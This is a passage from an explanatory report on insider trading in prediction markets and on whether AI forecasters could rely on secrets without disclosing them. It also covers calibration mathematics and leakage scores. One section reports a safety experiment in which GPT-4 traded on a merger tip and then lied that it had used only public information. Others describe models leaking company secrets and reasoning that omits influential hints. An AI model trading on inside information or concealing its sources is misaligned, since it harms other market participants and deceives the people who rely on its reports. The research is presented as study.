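Military markets raise the average of the institutional group they belong to, so long shots on the group's other subjects, which include court rulings, appointments and central bank decisions, must have won less than 27.6% of the time. The unusual success is therefore specific to military markets, not to government decisions in general.

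Timing adds to the suspicion, because winning long shots outnumbered losing ones in most of the last twelve hours before military markets closed. But the collective counted back from when Polymarket settled each market, which can be some time after the event, so some winners may have read the news faster than other people.

The 52% figure is also based on less evidence than the number of bets suggests, because many bets depended on the same event. When the US struck Iranian nuclear sites on Saturday, June 21, 2025, Polymarket had separate contracts on a strike by Saturday, by Sunday and by Monday, and all three paid out. Eight wallets had placed 19 long-shot bets totaling $164,292 on these contracts and made $1.8 million, so a single strike accounted for 19 successful bets. A few wars that surprised the public could produce a high win rate even without insiders, as Donald Trump's 2024 victory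 did for long-shot bets on that election.

The details of the June bets are still hard to explain by luck. Most came in the hours before the attack, which used decoy bombers to hide its timing, and prices jumped at the same time. Four of the eight wallets had bought almost nothing but winning contracts and kept nearly all of them to the end. Ordinary traders often sell when a 10-cent contract rises to 90 cents, in case the operation is cancelled.

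The collective's second report, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), tried to identify the most likely insiders among 12,355 wallets that had placed long-shot bets. It calls them "orcas", which it defines as wallets that bet on only one or two types of market and win at least 75% of their long shots. It found 556 orcas, 152 of them active in military markets. Those 152 won more than $8 million, according to the collective's announcement of the results, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*.

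Orcas earned an average return of 132%, while wallets that bet often and in large amounts lost about 2%. This comparison is nearly meaningless because only winning wallets count as orcas. Over half of the orcas placed their first long shot within two days of opening an account, which is stronger evidence of inside information, though excited newcomers do that too.

Other traders seem to copy orcas, which is the report's most useful finding for an AI that reads prices. Polymarket publishes every trade on a blockchain, under a wallet address instead of a name, and some traders use AI bots that look for suspicious purchases and alert them so they can make the same bet. Before the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, large traders and bots bought the same contracts after orcas did. These later buyers may have been reacting to the same news, but if they were copying, a fairly small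 purchase by an insider could move the price a long way.

### Accuracy without insiders

Other research suggests that inside information is not the main source of trading success. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. These users mostly place limit orders, in which a trader sets a price and waits for someone to accept it. This suits patient traders better than insiders who have to act quickly. After examining the most successful accounts in detail, Akey and colleagues concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest winners. There could still be many insiders who make smaller profits.

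Large early bets are right only slightly more often than the average trade. Qin and Yang looked at the first large trades in each market, where informed traders might be expected to act. These trades were on the right side 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for all trades. Runs of large trades in the same direction did no better than average.

Qin and Yang also found that prices were less accurate in markets with more one-sided trading. Researchers often treat one-sided trading as a sign that some traders know more than others, and measure it with VPIN, a scale from 0 to 1. Across 1,019 settled markets, a VPIN 0.1 higher was associated with a Brier score about 0.02 worse.

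This result is a reason to doubt that more informed trading always improves prices, but it doesn't show that insiders make them worse. The measure may not identify insiders, since enthusiastic amateurs can also all buy the same side. Questions that are hard to forecast may also attract informed traders because there is more money to make on them. Qin and Yang averaged each market's error over its whole life, so a market on a surprise strike would have a large average error because of the weeks before any insider arrived, even if the insider then improved the price. They had VPIN for only three of their eight categories and describe the result as indicative.

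Markets also do well on subjects where secrets are scarce. Mitts and Ofir cite a Federal Reserve study in which Kalshi's prices forecast inflation and economic growth at least as well as professional forecasters did. The evidence from company earnings is harder to interpret. According to Gomez-Cram, prediction markets correctly forecast 78% of results the day before companies announced them, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. Employees know these results in advance, so leaks could explain part of the difference. But traders can also keep updating a price after analysts stop revising their estimates.

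A rough calculation suggests that political insiders could add little to Polymarket's average accuracy. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective classes 7,547 of Polymarket's 435,672 settled markets as political questions with a high risk of insider trading. Suppose each had a well-calibrated price of 17%. Its expected Brier score would be 0.17 × 0.83, or 0.141. If insiders fully revealed all of those outcomes, the average score across all markets would improve by only about 0.002.

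However, high-risk markets account for about 15% of all the money wagered. Weighted by money, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.02, which is substantial next to the market's average error of 0.077 on ForecastBench. The calculation leaves out corporate and personal secrets, but real insiders reveal much less than everything they know, as the 8-cent Maduro contracts show.

### Which questions are most likely to carry a secret

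Insider trading is most likely on questions that a small group decides on behalf of an institution. A military strike involves planners, pilots and officials, any of whom might trade or talk. Prizes are similar, because a committee chooses the winner before the announcement. Nobel officials investigated bets placed hours before the 2025 Peace Prize announcement. An election has few insiders because millions of people decide it. Questions about what a politician will say fall in between, since few people know the words in advance and the politician may change them at the last moment.

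Questions about one person or company carry more private information than questions about the whole economy. In 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, Bartlett and O'Hara found that trades moved prices more in markets on a single person or company, and almost all of that movement lasted. The direction of very one-sided trading helped predict the outcome in these markets, but not in markets on things such as share indexes or the price of Bitcoin. Bartlett and O'Hara count trading based on honest research as informed trading, so the difference doesn't measure insider trading alone.

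They also found that "Yes" contracts on individual people and companies are generally too expensive, because many traders overestimate the chance that something will happen. An AI forecaster that copies these prices therefore copies this bias along with any inside information they reflect.

Inside information is worth more when it includes an exact date. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involve contracts on whether something will happen by a certain date. The public may realise that an attack is likely, but only the planners know the day. In a sample of contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, "Yes" cost an average of 10 cents when the contract named a single day and 43 cents when it covered more than a week. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet would earn $9,000 on a single-day contract and about $1,300 on a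 longer one.

Even people who know of an operation weeks ahead may wait until the last hours to bet, because plans can change. ForecastBench uses ten-day-old prices, so it misses most last-minute insider trading. An AI forecaster that looks up the current price on the evening before a strike is much more likely to get a price that reflects inside information.

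## How else can secrets reach an AI forecaster, and would it say so?

A secret can also reach an AI forecaster without moving a market price. It could be in the training data, a document a user uploads, a leaked file that turns up in a search, or a database the forecaster's owner connects to it. Lawyers and commentators mostly describe these routes as possibilities. The best-documented route is tools that follow the bets of suspected insiders. At least one of these tools connects directly to AI assistants. Readers can't rely on a forecaster's explanation to reveal any of this, because language models often leave out things that influenced their answers.

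### Confidential files in training data

Developers train language models on so much text that they could include a confidential file without knowing it, and models sometimes memorise rare details. The Tynan Files' *Does ChatGPT know who you are or where you live?* describes how researchers got ChatGPT to repeat people's names, email addresses and phone numbers. However, those details came from text on the internet, and repeating a phone number is very different from using a company's secret to predict something.

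A single secret file in the training data probably wouldn't help a model much. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment with planted articles, one copy helped only slightly, and a confidential file might well appear only once. The file would also be weeks or months old before anyone could use the model. If it described a planned merger, the companies may have announced it by then.

Patterns in confidential data can stay useful longer than the individual data points. *AI, MNPI, and the SEC*, an article by the law firm Gesmer Updegrove, considers a trading firm that trains a model on inside information such as its clients' orders. Suppose the orders show that a large pension fund always sells shares in the last week of the quarter. The model could use that habit to forecast prices long after the orders themselves had stopped mattering. The firm might never find out that a forecast relied on them, because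 models keep no record of which data shaped an answer.

That example is hypothetical, but firms sometimes fail to protect such data from their own staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that in 2018 and 2019 the trading firm Virtu Financial gave employees broad access to clients' order data through a shared login. Virtu settled the case, which didn't involve AI, for $2.5 million. A model trained on everything those employees could see would have learned from the clients' orders too.

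### Documents that users share

In November 2025, the cryptocurrency commentator Nic Carter asked whether a chatbot could pass on a stock tip by accident. Blockchain.News' *AI Chat Suggests M&A Target Stock* (2025) summarises his scenario. Someone uploads confidential merger papers for a legal review. Another user later asks which shares to buy, and the chatbot recommends the takeover target.

Chatbots normally keep different users' conversations separate, so for the information to get from one to another, the developer would have to train a later model on the papers or store uploads where the system can retrieve them for other users. Training would probably leave only a faint and outdated memory of the papers. Carter raised the scenario as a question and did not claim it had happened.

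Employees give chatbots plenty of confidential information. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* cites research in which 38% of employees shared sensitive work information with AI tools. In another study, 80% of American office workers used AI in their jobs, but only 22% used only tools their employer provided. These figures show that confidential information leaves companies, but not that it ever reaches other users.

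A leak within one firm seems more likely. *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a guide by Michael, Griswold and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, warns about AI agents that put documents from several deals into one shared knowledge base. Someone working on one takeover could ask about an industry and get an answer based on another client's plans. The system searches the documents directly and doesn't need to be trained on them, so its answer can include secrets that are still current, in their original words.

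The same problem can arise when a firm connects a forecasting tool to its own data. Michael and colleagues consider it obvious that a firm shouldn't give a model inside information about a company whose shares the model may trade. Information that a private company provided under a confidentiality agreement and data from a supplier whose contract restricts its use are harder cases. An employee might ask whether a company will miss its sales target and get an excellent forecast, without learning that the forecast came from the company's unpublished accounts.

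### Leaked documents on the open web

A forecaster with a search tool can read whatever its search engine finds, whether or not the owner agreed to publish it. On May 2, 2022, Politico published a draft Supreme Court opinion that would end the constitutional right to abortion, more than seven weeks before the court issued its ruling. If someone had asked a modern AI forecaster about the case that month, one search would probably have found the draft. The forecast would have relied on a leak from the court, but its source list would have shown a respected news outlet.

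Hacked files could reach a forecaster in the same way, directly or through reporters who summarise them. A famous leak gives an AI system little advantage over human forecasters and traders, who read the same news. An obscure file could give it a larger advantage, since a system that reads hundreds of pages for one question is more likely to find it.

### Tools that follow suspected insiders

Polymarket's trades are public, so software can search them for bets that look like an insider's. One such tool is Insider Finder, from the data service Polysights. Bloomberg's *The Man Betting on Insider Trading as Prediction Markets Boom* (2026) describes how the tool scans Polymarket for unusually large transactions.

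In October 2025, the tool flagged a new account that had bet $40,000 on OpenAI launching a web browser by the end of the month. Polysights posted the alert on X, where its followers could copy the bet. OpenAI launched the browser soon afterwards, and the account made $7,000. Another service, Unusual Whales, later identified 13 new accounts that had together bet $309,486 on the launch date. All were opened within 40 hours of the announcement, Gizmodo reports.

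About 85% of the trades that Polysights' creator, Tre Upshaw, flagged and posted on X were winners, according to Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business*. That win rate is good evidence of inside information only if most of the flagged bets cost much less than 85 cents per contract, because someone who buys at 85 cents has to win 85% of the time just to break even. If the browser account held its contracts until they paid out, its $7,000 profit on $40,000 means it paid about that price, so the market already gave the launch an 85% chance.

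Some trackers use AI to search. Dubach describes a system from Compound AI whose agents query a database of Polymarket trades. It found the suspected Google insider again after the account changed its username, along with a second account that had profited from the same markets. It also found accounts that were unusually good at predicting OpenAI's launch dates, including at least one that bet on nothing else. Other programmers have built bots that copy such accounts. One reportedly turned $5,700 into $80,000 during the Maduro operation, though people are more likely to publicise a bot that wins than one that loses.

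A forecaster could use these tools without placing any bets. The tracking service 0xinsider lets AI assistants such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI connect to it and run a query called "insider radar", which returns groups of coordinated accounts and suspiciously timed trades. An assistant could use it to check for suspected insiders before giving a probability. Unlike a forecaster that only reads a price, it would be looking for secrets on purpose, which may affect who is legally responsible.

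The flags may not improve forecasts much. 0xinsider describes scoring trades in settled markets, partly by how cheaply the trader bought the winning side, and nobody can know which side will win while the question is open. Of the 27,524 trades it flagged, 91.4% came within an hour of the market settling. By then the event has often already happened, and some traders may just have seen the result before the exchange recorded it.

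An innocent trader can also look like an insider. The New York Times raised questions about a Polymarket user's winning bets on the 2026 Senate elections, but *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (Abrams, 2026) found a broader trading history that suggested other explanations. A search for insiders can miss a suspect, too. *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets* (Gillison, 2026) reports that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective doesn't count Van Dyke, the soldier who has pleaded not guilty to betting on the Maduro operation with classified information, among its suspected military insiders because he built up his position too slowly.

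These suspicions can reach a forecaster through an ordinary search. Basis Desk's *Polymarket Insider Telemetry & NegRisk Arb Dossier* (2026), an AI-generated article from December 6, covers 120 Polymarket contracts and reports ten profiles of suspected insiders. A forecaster that searched for one of those contracts could find the article and raise its probability estimate based on another program's guess that a trader had inside information.

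### A simulated trader that hid its tip

A 2023 experiment gives users a reason to be cautious about trusting a forecaster to say whether it relied on a secret. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage investments for an invented company. Fortune (2023) reported on the demonstration when Apollo presented it at the UK's AI summit.

The researchers put the model under pressure, Manabat writes. A manager emailed that the company needed better results, the model's search for safer trades failed, and a colleague predicted a market downturn. Another employee then told the model about an unannounced merger and warned it not to trade on the news. In some runs, it traded anyway. It usually wrote in its private reasoning that the trade was illegal but worth the risk. When someone later asked about the merger, it answered that it had used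 only public information and "internal discussion", according to The Wealth Advisor.

This doesn't show how often this behaviour would occur in normal use. The researchers deliberately looked for a situation that would produce it, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Michael and colleagues accept that newer models may be less likely to act this way. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models in fictional companies, and many passed sensitive information to competitors at least some of the time when their goals conflicted with the company's. That experiment was also designed to provoke bad behaviour, and it tested whether models would leak secrets, not whether they would admit to using them.

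Apollo's researchers could catch the lie because they had planted the tip themselves. Manabat points out that someone using a real forecaster wouldn't know which secret to ask about.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

A model can also fail to mention a source without intending to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

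Young used the same method on 12 openly available models and 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied by type of hint.

| What the hint told the model | How often its reasoning acknowledged the hint |
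|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models disclosed the improper source in the last case about four times in five, which seems encouraging, but that hint began "Through unauthorized access to the answer key database". A price that an insider has moved comes with no such statement of its source. It is more like the professor's opinion, because it is a number from a source that seems well informed, and models failed to acknowledge the professor hint almost half the time.

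The wording may also explain why DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, nearly twice as often as in Chen and colleagues' earlier one. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader standard, and that the model may have changed between the tests.

Models may also acknowledge harmful hints more often than helpful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds for forecasting, an AI forecaster would probably seldom disclose that it used a market price, because a market price is usually a helpful hint.

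Training a model to be accurate could make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues found that when training led models to use hints more, the models still mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. A developer who rewards a forecaster only for accurate probabilities might get a similar result, since the reward is the same whether or not the explanation mentions the price.

Even when the reasoning mentions a source, the user may not see it. Young used a rough keyword count to compare the models' reasoning with their final answers. About 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. The test probably exaggerates the gap, because the models had to choose between four options rather than explain their answers. Someone who asks a forecaster for its reasons should get a fuller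 account, though it may still omit something in the reasoning.

A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that models acknowledged the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, but a second method, which first searched for telltale phrases, gave 97.3%. Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while a phrase search could count any reference to it. Similarly, a forecaster could list Polymarket among 30 sources without revealing that its probability came almost entirely from there.

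Other research supports treating a model's reasoning as useful but incomplete evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard tests without planted hints, although models trained to reason did better. A later review, *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), covers experiments that alter or remove reasoning steps to see whether the answer changes. The written steps mattered more on problems that required more computation and in models trained to reason. Larger models without that training often gave answers that didn't depend on the steps they wrote.

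### How a borrowed number gets public reasons

In the earlier example, the officer's purchases push the price of the Iran contract from 10 cents to 40. An AI forecaster finds the new price, along with news that an aircraft carrier is heading for the region and that talks have stalled. It answers 38% and cites the carrier and the talks. Both reports are true, public and relevant, and they explain why a strike is possible. But if the forecaster had read the same reports before the officer's purchases, it might have answered 12%. In that case, the increase to 38% came from the price, which the forecaster didn't cite.

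This can happen easily because news articles rarely give probabilities. A model can find ten good reasons to expect a strike and still have no obvious way to turn them into a number. It can take the number from a market price and use the news to give the kind of explanation that users expect, so someone who checks every citation will find nothing wrong.

The source can also be lost before the forecast reaches the reader. Suppose five runs research the question separately and only one finds the market price. That run raises the average, but a summary of all five may focus on the news they all found. Or the forecaster may read an article that puts the risk of war at "around 40%" without citing Polymarket as the source of the figure. Then even an honest model couldn't name the market.

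AI forecasters sometimes disclose that they used a market price, as the Financial Times' system did when it reported relying heavily on market trackers. Such a statement is fairly good evidence that the system saw the price, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't. Even an honest system could report only that it used Polymarket, not that an officer had moved the price.

### The evidence on real AI forecasters

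No court or regulator is known to have found that an AI forecaster's accuracy came from misappropriated information. Michael and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no reported case had yet addressed insider trading by or through an AI model. As of that spring, Manabat knew of no real-world example of an AI system going beyond its instructions and trading on inside information, as GPT-4 had in the experiment.

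The lack of cases is only modest evidence that it hasn't happened. Researchers who study AI forecasters have mostly looked for leaked outcomes and copied prices, not stolen secrets. An investigator would need to know what the system had read and how much that affected the forecast. But most forecasting questions have few insiders or none, so there is no reason to assume that secrets explain the good scores of today's leading systems.

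In the closest documented example, reported by Gillison, a trading bot bet $200,000 on military action hours before the US struck Iran in June 2025. A suspected insider had already made the same bet, and a large trader followed the bot with $100,000. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that bots and large traders like these took most of the overall profits. If the first trader knew about the strike and the bot copied the bet, the bot profited from a military secret that nobody had given it. But the collective accepts that suspected insiders may have been lucky, and nobody has shown what the first trader knew.

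## Can good calibration hide the use of secrets, and what would reveal it?

Good calibration can hide the use of secrets. Probabilities worked out correctly from a stolen document are just as well calibrated as those worked out from the news, so even a perfect calibration record doesn't show where a forecaster got its information. Other checks can reveal more, but each can miss the use of secrets, and most need data saved before the event.

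### Why calibration can't reveal the source

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30% chance, relying on news reports for 60 of them and on prices that insiders had moved for the other 40. If it interprets both kinds of evidence correctly, about 18 of the 60 events and about 12 of the 40 will happen. Someone checking its calibration will find that about 30 of the 100 events happened, as forecast.

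The same is true of any information. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that every probability conditional on some body of information is calibrated. Let Y be the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), G everything the forecaster knows, and p the probability of the event given G. Writing E for an average, the proof is one line:

E[Y | p] = E[ E[Y | G] | p ] = E[ p | p ] = p.

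The left side is the share of events that happen among those to which the forecaster gave probability p. This share equals p regardless of what G contains or how the forecaster got it. For example, a forecast of 30% could come from a close opinion poll in one case and a stolen memo in another. If we group the events by what the forecaster knew, 30% of the events in each group happen, because 30% is their probability given that knowledge. The rate across all the groups is therefore also 30%.

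Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that a forecast is calibrated only if it is the correct probability given some body of information. But that information can be almost nothing. Someone who always forecasts the long-run average is calibrated, and *Calibeating* (2022) recalls that Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 how to generate rain forecasts that are sure to be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. So a forecaster with a good calibration record may know almost nothing, may have done honest research, or may have used stolen information.

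Calibration is popular partly because outsiders can check it using only the forecasts and the outcomes. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) notes that they can do this without access to the forecaster's information. The check is therefore useful for testing a commercial system whose workings are private, but for the same reason it can't identify where the system's information came from.

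A developer can also improve calibration after the system makes a forecast. Many systems finish with an arithmetic correction, such as the one that moves Bridgewater's forecasts away from 50%. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that such a correction can remove calibration error but can't add information the forecast lacked.

Real forecasters aren't perfectly calibrated, and their errors would sometimes reveal the use of secrets. Suppose one of a system's five runs finds a leaked document and the system averages all five forecasts. Satopää shows that averaging calibrated forecasts based on different information produces an overly cautious forecast, so the events that the system thinks likely would happen even more often than it predicts. But an obscure, legitimate article found by one run would have the same effect, and the system's final correction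 might hide the effect anyway.

### What a leak does to the score

Secrets do affect accuracy. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

To calculate them, put all questions with the same forecast into one group. Let p be a group's forecast, c the share of its events that happened, and b the share of all events that happened. Then, averaging over all questions,

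- calibration error = average of (p − c)²
- discrimination = average of (c − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b).

Uncertainty is the score for answering b every time, so it depends on the questions, not the forecaster. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) explains the other two terms as differences between Brier scores. Discrimination is the improvement from answering c for each group instead of b for everything. Calibration error is the penalty for answering p when c would have been right.

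In a set of 1,000 questions, half the events have a 10% chance given public information, and half have a 30% chance. An honest forecaster gives those probabilities. The expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on the first half and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the second, an average of 0.15. About 200 events happen, so b is 0.2 and uncertainty is 0.16. Each group's rate differs from b by 0.1, so discrimination is 0.01. Calibration error is zero, so the three terms give the same score, 0 − 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.15.

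Then the outcomes leak for 400 of the questions, 200 from each half. The forecaster gives 0% or 100% on those and is always right, so they score zero. The other 600 still average 0.15, which makes 0.09 overall. About 80 of the 400 leaked events happen (20 from the first half and 60 from the second). Discrimination is now

(80 × 0.8² + 320 × 0.2² + 600 × 0.1²) ÷ 1,000 = 0.07.

Calibration error is still zero, because every event given 100% happened and no event given 0% did. The whole improvement is in discrimination.

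Better research would also have increased discrimination. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that adding information never worsens the expected score of a forecaster who uses it correctly, and improves it whenever the information changes the forecast. This holds whether the information is public or stolen, so choosing the forecaster with the best score can mean choosing the one with the best access to secrets.

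### When the leaks stop or turn out to be false

If the leaks stop and the forecaster goes back to public information, its score returns to 0.15. Its calibration error is zero throughout, so anyone who looked only at calibration would have no warning.

This assumes the forecaster notices that the leaks have stopped. In the earlier example of a contract on a military strike, a large purchase justified raising the probability from 17% to 51%, and an evening without one justified lowering it to 10%. Suppose the insiders leave, and large purchases now happen on 10% of evenings whether or not a strike is coming. The right answer is then 17% every evening, but a forecaster that hasn't noticed the change still answers 51% or 10%. Its expected Brier score worsens from 0.118 to 0.157. Always answering 17% would score 0.141, so reacting to the purchases now makes its forecasts worse.

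Someone could also plant false trades to make a government or company believe a strike was coming, buying "Yes" contracts and accepting the loss when it didn't happen. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose 60 of the 400 apparent leaks are false and lead the forecaster to give 100% to events that don't happen. Each receives the maximum penalty of 1, which adds 0.06 to the average score and cancels the entire improvement from the real leaks.

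| Situation | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public information only | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 400 outcomes leak | 0 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 60 of the 400 leaks are false | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Leaks stop | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Calibration does expose the false trades, since only 80 of the 140 events given 100% now happen, but only after people have acted on the forecasts. A forecaster that learned from this could answer 57% instead of 100% the next time it saw such a trade. If the rate of fakes stayed the same, it would score about 0.124, still better than with no leaks. The person planting the trades could then plant more.

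### Questions that somebody could know the answer to

One way to check whether a forecaster uses secrets is to compare its accuracy on events that someone could know about in advance with its accuracy on events that nobody could. If a cabinet makes a decision on Monday and announces it on Friday, ministers and their staff know the decision before the public does. Nobody knows on Monday whether a large earthquake will strike on Friday. A forecaster that does surprisingly well on cabinet decisions but no better than geologists' long-run averages on earthquakes may have access to secrets.

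The forecaster may also just be good at politics. Speeches, budgets and past votes offer public clues to cabinet decisions, so any competent forecaster should do better on those questions. A fairer test would compare the forecaster with one that uses only known public sources, and measure how its lead differs between the two kinds of question.

According to *On Individual Risk* (2014), two forecasters that use the same information must make practically identical forecasts in the long run if both are calibrated on every group of cases that someone could pick out with that information. So if one forecaster keeps disagreeing with the other and keeps being right, it must be using other information.

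This result is hard to apply for two reasons. First, its condition is much stricter than ordinary calibration, and no real forecaster extracts everything from the public record, so the more accurate of two forecasters may only have read the same articles more carefully. Second, it allows any finite number of exceptions, so a forecaster that used a secret on five questions out of 5,000 would pass.

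Comparing forecasts from different days gives a sharper test. On Sunday nobody knows what the cabinet will decide, but by Tuesday a few dozen people might. If the forecaster's lead over the other forecaster grows suddenly between those days without any public news, differences in subject or difficulty can't explain it. However, the other forecaster may have missed a clue.

Earthquakes are more useful for detecting a different leak, in which a forecaster has access to the outcomes during a backtest. A forecaster that gives high probabilities to the right earthquakes must have had that access, because nobody knew beforehand that they would happen.

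### Running the forecast again without a source

A developer can also remove one source, run the same system again and see how much the forecast changes. ForecastBench does this by running its own models with and without the market price.

The method can estimate a source's value before any outcome is known. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show how a score changes when a forecaster adds new information to what it already has. If the forecasts before and after are both calibrated, the Brier score improves by the average squared gap between them. If adding market prices typically moves the forecasts by 20 percentage points, the prices should improve the score by about 0.04. In the example with 1,000 questions, the average squared gap between the honest and leaked forecasts is 0.06, which equals the difference between their Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.09.

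Some of the gap will be noise, because the same system gives different answers each time. If separate runs vary by about five percentage points around their average, two runs with identical sources will have an average squared gap of about 0.005. The developer therefore needs to run each version several times and subtract the variation between runs that used the same sources.

The bigger weakness is that the system can get the same information in more than one way. If a developer blocks Polymarket's website, the system may find the same price in a news article or a similar one on Kalshi. Blocking either source alone might not change the forecast, even though the forecast depends on having at least one of them. Blocking websites also doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

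Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measures what a forecaster adds to a public source, the market price. Simply subtracting the price's Brier score from each forecaster's wouldn't change the ranking when everyone answers the same questions, because the same number is subtracted from every score. A forecaster who is good at copying the price would still do well.

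Its authors, who build forecasting systems themselves, instead predicted outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the AI forecast together, and measured how much adding the forecast improved the fit. They used 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. After correction for small samples, the AI models improved the fit by about 0.001 nats (a unit of information), raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09 nats, or 9%. The human figure comes from 23 people in a single round, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Systems entered by outside teams, which used search and other tools, seemed to add slightly more than the models alone.

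This measure can show that a group of models mostly repeats the market price, but it is too noisy to judge individual systems. It also can't be used to distinguish insight from secrets, because a system that had found a leaked cabinet paper would appear to add a great deal of information beyond the market price, just as a brilliant analyst would.

### How much of the price move came before the news

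Another check concerns the market itself. If a price moves most of the way to the outcome before the public hears anything, someone may have known. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, turns this idea into an Information Leakage Score:

score = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (outcome − opening price).

Suppose a contract opens at 20 cents, stands at 60 cents just before the news, and pays $1. The price rose 40 of the total 80 cents before the news, so the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the price just before the news was the same as the opening price, and a negative score means it had moved away from the outcome. Nechepurenko connects the score to Murphy's decomposition by treating it as the share of the market's discrimination that came before the news. This can hold only on average across many markets, because discrimination has no meaning for a single event.

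A high score doesn't show that anyone used a secret, since honest research can move a price early too. The score can also be high when the price barely moves. One contract opened at 94 cents, reached 99.6 before the assumed time of the news and then paid out, which gave a score of 0.93 for a rise of less than six cents. Nechepurenko therefore excludes contracts that open below 10 cents or above 90, and those whose price moves by less than five cents in total. The score should also stay about the same if the assumed time of the news changes slightly.

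That last condition causes the most trouble. Nechepurenko first tried the score on 725 contracts about politics, companies and regulation, and compared them with 683 others, mostly on sports and on counts such as the number of someone's tweets. Secrets should matter more in the first group, but positive scores were more common in the second. This was probably because Nechepurenko didn't know when each piece of news had broken and assumed that it came 24 hours before Polymarket settled the contract. That assumption is reasonable for a football match, but political news often comes out days before settlement, so the "early" price moves included reactions to public news.

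Knowing the right date isn't enough to identify insider trading either. Another contract was on whether a certain politician would appear in the US government's files on Jeffrey Epstein. It opened at 17 cents and scored 0.55 with the assumed date and 0.57 with the date the relevant photographs were released. But one account had made 92.6% of the "Yes" purchases before the release, and it had traded in more than 5,000 markets since 2022, which looks more like a professional trader than an insider. The price later crashed and recovered while traders argued over whether a photograph counted as a file. Nechepurenko concludes that the 0.57 score was not evidence of insider trading.

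#### One usable contract out of eighteen

Most documented insider cases involve contracts on whether something will happen by a deadline, so Nechepurenko adapted the score to use the price one minute before the public could observe the event. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) tests this version on 18 contracts related to the US-Iran conflict.

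An AI model searching the web found a reliable event date for 16 of the contracts. In five of those, the event had begun before the contract opened, which left 11. Only two of the 11 had the necessary price records, and the price of one had moved too little to score. So just one contract, "US forces enter Iran by April 30", met all the data requirements.

The contract opened at 25 cents on March 18 and was at 33.5 cents just before a US special operations mission in Iran, which news reports dated to April 3. It paid out $1, so the score was 0.085 ÷ 0.75, or 0.113, meaning that about 11% of the price's total move came before the mission. The price had fallen over the previous day and didn't change in the last two hours before the mission, which one would not expect if insiders had been buying at the last minute.

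Traders then decided that the mission probably didn't count as US forces entering Iran, and the price fell almost to zero before Polymarket settled the contract as "Yes" on April 9. If Nechepurenko had used the price from an hour before settlement, the score would have been −0.331, which would have made a dispute about the wording look like a market that had been wrong all along.

A larger study had similar problems. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* started with 12,708 contracts on subjects where insiders might trade. Only 88 produced a score, and only 12 of those scores were stable when the assumed time changed. A second attempt to date a sample of the events gave the same day as the first in 57.8% of cases. Of 32 contracts linked to publicly reported insider cases, only one could be scored. It was on whether US regulators would approve a Bitcoin fund, and its score was 0.012. Fourteen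 of the others could not be scored because words such as "strike" or "custody" made it unclear which event would count.

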